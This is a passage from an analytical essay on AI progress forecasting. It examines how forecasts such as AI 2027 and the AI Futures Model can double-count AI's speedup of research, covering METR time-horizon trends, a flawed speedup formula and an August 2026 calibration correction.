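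Counting AI assistance twice changes the forecast more when the trend line is fitted to 2026 alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI multiplies the pace of overall progress by about 1.2 in May and 1.7 in the autumn. With 1.05 for January, the average for the year is around 1.3. Suppose a forecaster takes the doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, assumes that it reflects 2026 only, and multiplies the pace by a constant 1.7. Time horizons then reach ten years in June 2028. Dividing the pace by 1.3 first, to remove the AI assistance already in the trend, moves the date to December 2028. With METR's older trend line, the same double counting would change the date by less than two weeks.

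Refitting a trend to the latest data usually improves a forecast because it picks up recent changes. But the refitted trend also includes more of the effect of AI assistance, so a forecaster who refits without re-estimating v₀ makes a larger error each time.

### How much help the 2025 trends contained

In a forum discussion of the time-horizon trend, one participant objected that adding an AI speedup to the trend counted the speedup twice. Research engineers were already reporting that AI made them more than three times as fast, the participant argued, so the trend had to include the effect. The reply was that AI had so far sped up progress by a single-digit percentage, too little to distinguish from zero in the data.

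Others in the discussion doubted the engineers' figure. One programmer, whose work suited AI unusually well, reported a gain of perhaps 1.5 times, or 2 in a good week. Another guess was that even a threefold speedup in coding might speed up algorithmic progress by only about 30%. If so, and if software supplies half of progress, the trend would be 15% steeper than human research alone would produce.

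The participant who raised the objection also suggested that programmers' productivity had been growing exponentially for about two years, and that the trend line already reflected this. But exponential growth from a very low level has little effect. A speedup that doubles from 1% to 2% and then to 4% still hardly changes the pace of research.

AI 2027's timelines model avoids most of the double counting because it defines speedup relative to research that uses 2024's AI, rather than research that uses no AI. If the trend also describes 2024, this speedup is already the ratio v/v₀ and needs no further correction.

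However, the project used several baselines. In an exchange with a reader, one author explained that a survey had asked people to imagine research without any AI released after 2022, while the figures beside the scenario probably excluded only AI released after 2023. The timelines and takeoff models also allowed AI from 2024. The author preferred a recent baseline because people find it easier to imagine working with slightly older tools than with none. The reader worried that most people would assume a comparison with no AI, and would underestimate how much AI was speeding up research.

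These differences have a small effect because AI from 2023 and 2024 was not very useful for research. The model starts with a research speedup of 1.1 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Lifland and Jurkovic based partly on data from 2024 and early 2025. In the worst case, those data already reflected the whole speedup, and the model starts 5% too fast. Lifland's date for the superhuman coder would then be two to three months too early if growth is exponential and inputs are steady, and about one month too early if growth is superexponential.

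### Two explanations for one acceleration

Double counting can also happen when a trend has recently become steeper. The AI 2027 forecast noted that time horizons had doubled every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019, and gave this as one reason to expect superexponential growth. The model then added AI's speedup of research. If AI's help had caused the recent acceleration, the forecast would be counting that help twice, once as evidence for superexponential growth and again as a speedup.

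In 2025, a critic objected that the model counts AI assistance twice. The Epoch AI data cited in the forecast showed steady algorithmic progress in absolute terms, while in the model AI was speeding it up. If AI was speeding up progress, the critic argued, that alone could explain METR's steeper trend, and the trend would no longer support a superexponential curve. Lifland replied that AI's speedup of research and the superexponential curve are separate effects.

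Lifland is right that both effects can exist together, and a model may include both. The critic's point is that any part of the acceleration that AI caused can't also be evidence for the curve. That part was small in early 2025, because horizons were doubling twice as fast as before, while a research speedup of 1.1 makes overall progress only 5% faster.

The same reasoning could go badly wrong with later data. Suppose the doubling time halves over five doublings. Someone who attributes all of this to superexponential growth would conclude that each doubling takes 13% less time than the last even without more help from AI. But if AI went from no help to speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.41 over the same period, that explains half of the acceleration, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. Without AI's help, each doubling would have taken only about 7% less time than the last.

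The next table shows how this changes a forecast with nine doublings left, the first of which would take four months at today's pace. In this example, AI makes overall progress for the rest of the period twice as fast as it would be with human researchers alone.

| Treatment of AI's past help | Wait |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 11 months |
| Removed from today's pace only | 16 months |
| Removed from today's pace and from the acceleration | 20 months |

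The formula above corrects the pace, which removes only about half of the error. The forecaster also has to decide how much of the curve's bend comes from AI and how much from reinforcement learning or any other one-time gain.

Titotal suspected that AI 2027's superexponential curve already included the effects of AI-driven research. In the discussion that followed *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal pointed out that the curve takes the time horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, even before the model adds any speedup from AI. Companies can't change their chips, data or staff much in five weeks, so something else has to make AI reliable at tasks ten times as long.

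The AI Futures Project's explanation is that very long tasks all depend on the same planning skills. titotal thought this intuition came from people, who spend years studying and learning from colleagues while working on a task of that size. For AI, the equivalent would be new algorithms and a new training run, which take longer than five weeks unless AI has already sped up the research. The objection is weaker for horizons of weeks or months than for these extreme ones, because the curve is much less steep there.

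### AI 2027's speedup formula in reverse

A third way to give AI too much credit is to draw the wrong curve between today's speedup and a later one. AI 2027's published code used the formula

m = m₀ · (m₁/m₀)^(p/P),

where m₀ is the research speedup in early 2025 and m₁ the speedup at the superhuman coder. P is the amount of progress between the two, in months at the human-only pace, and p is how much of it has happened so far. Negative values of p give the speedup that the formula implies for earlier years.

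In June 2025, titotal ran the formula backwards in time with Jurkovic's estimates, in which the speedup rises from 1.1 to 5.5. This gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, whether time horizons grew exponentially or superexponentially. A factor below 1 makes no sense as a measure of AI's help, because researchers who get nothing from AI can choose not to use it, which would leave the factor at 1. Jurkovic had estimated separately that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

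From these figures, titotal concluded that the formula made progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. But an increase from 0.6 to 1.1 is 83%. The percentages probably differ because the graph in the critique shows the overall pace, half of which comes from compute, whereas 1.1 is the speedup of software research alone. The model's overall pace in early 2025 was 1.05.

Recalculating both quantities from Jurkovic's median estimates supports this reading. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for superexponential growth in time horizons and the higher figure is for exponential growth.

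| Quantity | Early 2022, formula in the code | Early 2022, only AI's part grows | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of software research | 0.25 to 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Overall pace | 0.62 to 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The overall pace in 2025 is 53% to 69% higher than in 2022, which is consistent with titotal's 66%. But Jurkovic's estimate of 3% to 30% was about algorithmic progress, so it should be compared with the first row, where the formula implies that research was three to four and a half times as fast in 2025 as in 2022. The formula therefore conflicts with Jurkovic's estimate much more than the critique suggested.

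The formula fails because it makes all of m grow exponentially, including the part that comes from people. In early 2025, human researchers supplied 1.0 of the 1.1 and AI supplied 0.1. At earlier dates, the formula shrinks the human part along with AI's, so software research falls toward zero in the distant past. titotal calculated that the formula gives a factor of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if the speedup at the superhuman coder is about 1.17.

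One commenter on the critique proposed a simple fix that adds the contributions of people and AI and lets only AI's part grow. With Jurkovic's numbers and exponential growth in time horizons, AI's part rises from 0.1 to 4.5. Projected back to 2022, this version gives almost no AI help, which implies that research in 2025 is about 10% faster than in 2022, well within the range of 3% to 30%.

The fix also changes the forecast for later years. After another twelve months' worth of progress, the code's formula gives a research speedup of 1.64, rather than the 1.26 it would give if only AI's part grew, because the code also makes the human part grow. This bug shifted Lifland's median date by nine months.

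Some readers thought the formula shouldn't be run backwards. One noted that researchers don't use AI until it becomes useful, so the speedup has a floor of 1 and can't follow a smooth curve into the past. That describes what happened well, but it supports the additive version, which has this floor, over the formula in the code. titotal argued that 2025 is not a special year, and that a simulation started in 2022 should give the same figure for how much research had sped up by 2025.

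Lifland first responded in June 2025 that the total effect of including automated research seemed reasonable, though he had not yet looked closely at this part of the critique. The total was a poor test, because a path can start and end at sensible values and still be much too high in between. The AI Futures Project later agreed that it should pay more attention to backward projections, though it doesn't consider them decisive. A backward projection of time horizons, for instance, can be checked against only one noisy series, which METR assembled from three sets of tasks.

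### The August 2026 correction

The AI Futures Model replaced AI 2027's formula but had its own calibration problem. It sets the requirement for the Automated Coder (AC) by matching METR's time-horizon trend to the growth in effective compute over the same years.

Until August 2026, the forecasters assumed that effective compute was growing as fast as it would with human researchers alone, because a human-only history is easier to simulate. By that month, they thought AI was speeding up research noticeably, so effective compute was actually growing faster. Each doubling of the horizon had therefore taken more effective compute than the model assumed, which made the model's requirement for AC too low. The model then simulated progress with AI's help and reached this requirement too early.

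The forecasters now account for AI's current help when they calibrate the model. Their August update lists this among minor code changes, without giving the size of its effect on the forecast date. Their forecasts still moved slightly earlier that month, so other changes must have outweighed any delay it caused.

One can estimate the size of the error from the growth rates in METR's simple model, where compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. Suppose horizons double every four months and AC is ten doublings away. If AI's help stays at its current level, the trend continues and AC is 40 months away. A model with the old calibration predicts a shorter wait, even though progress has not accelerated.

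| Research speedup today | Effective compute per doubling, as the old calibration assumed | Actual effective compute per doubling | Wait with the old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 38 months |
| 1.3 | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 34 months |
| 2.2 | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold | 23 months |

Lifland estimated a speedup of 1.1 for the end of 2025, when the model came out, which made the error only about two months in this example. By August, Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift implied a speedup of about 1.3 and an error of about six months. The last row uses the middle of the range that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Without the correction, the model would now give a date almost a year and a half too early.

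These errors are upper estimates, because human researchers working without AI would have made less progress by now. They would have easier discoveries left, so they would improve software somewhat faster than the calculation assumes. Accounting for this would not change the order of the rows, and the correction would still matter far more with the November figures than it did when the forecasters made it.

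### Assisted trends as baselines

The opposite mistake is to assume that extrapolating a trend leaves out AI's help with research. METR's 2025 extrapolation comes close to leaving it out, but an extrapolation from late 2026 does not. Even without an explicit speedup, the later extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the recent pace will continue, and AI is part of that.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons reach ten years in mid-2029. If AI made overall progress 1.3 times as fast during the months this trend covers, human researchers alone would have needed about 4.7 months per doubling, and at that rate horizons would reach ten years in spring 2030. If AI instead made progress 1.7 times as fast throughout, the doubling time without it would be 6.1 months and the date mid-2031. That doubling time is close to METR's older figure of 6.8 months (207 days), so AI's help would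 account for most of the difference between the two trends.

The difference between a model's forecast and the 2029 date understates the effect of AI research by about ten months to two years. The uplift method has the same limitation, because the observed growth in coding uplift came from companies whose researchers were using AI. It doesn't count AI's help twice, though, since it never multiplies the trend by a speedup.

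Extending the 2026 trend assumes that AI will keep getting better at research or that something else will replace that source of growth. Part of the growth in research effort during 2026 came from AI becoming more useful, and in Kwa's model, staff and chips alone grow too slowly to sustain the trend. The trend therefore doesn't show what would happen if AI's help stayed at its present level.
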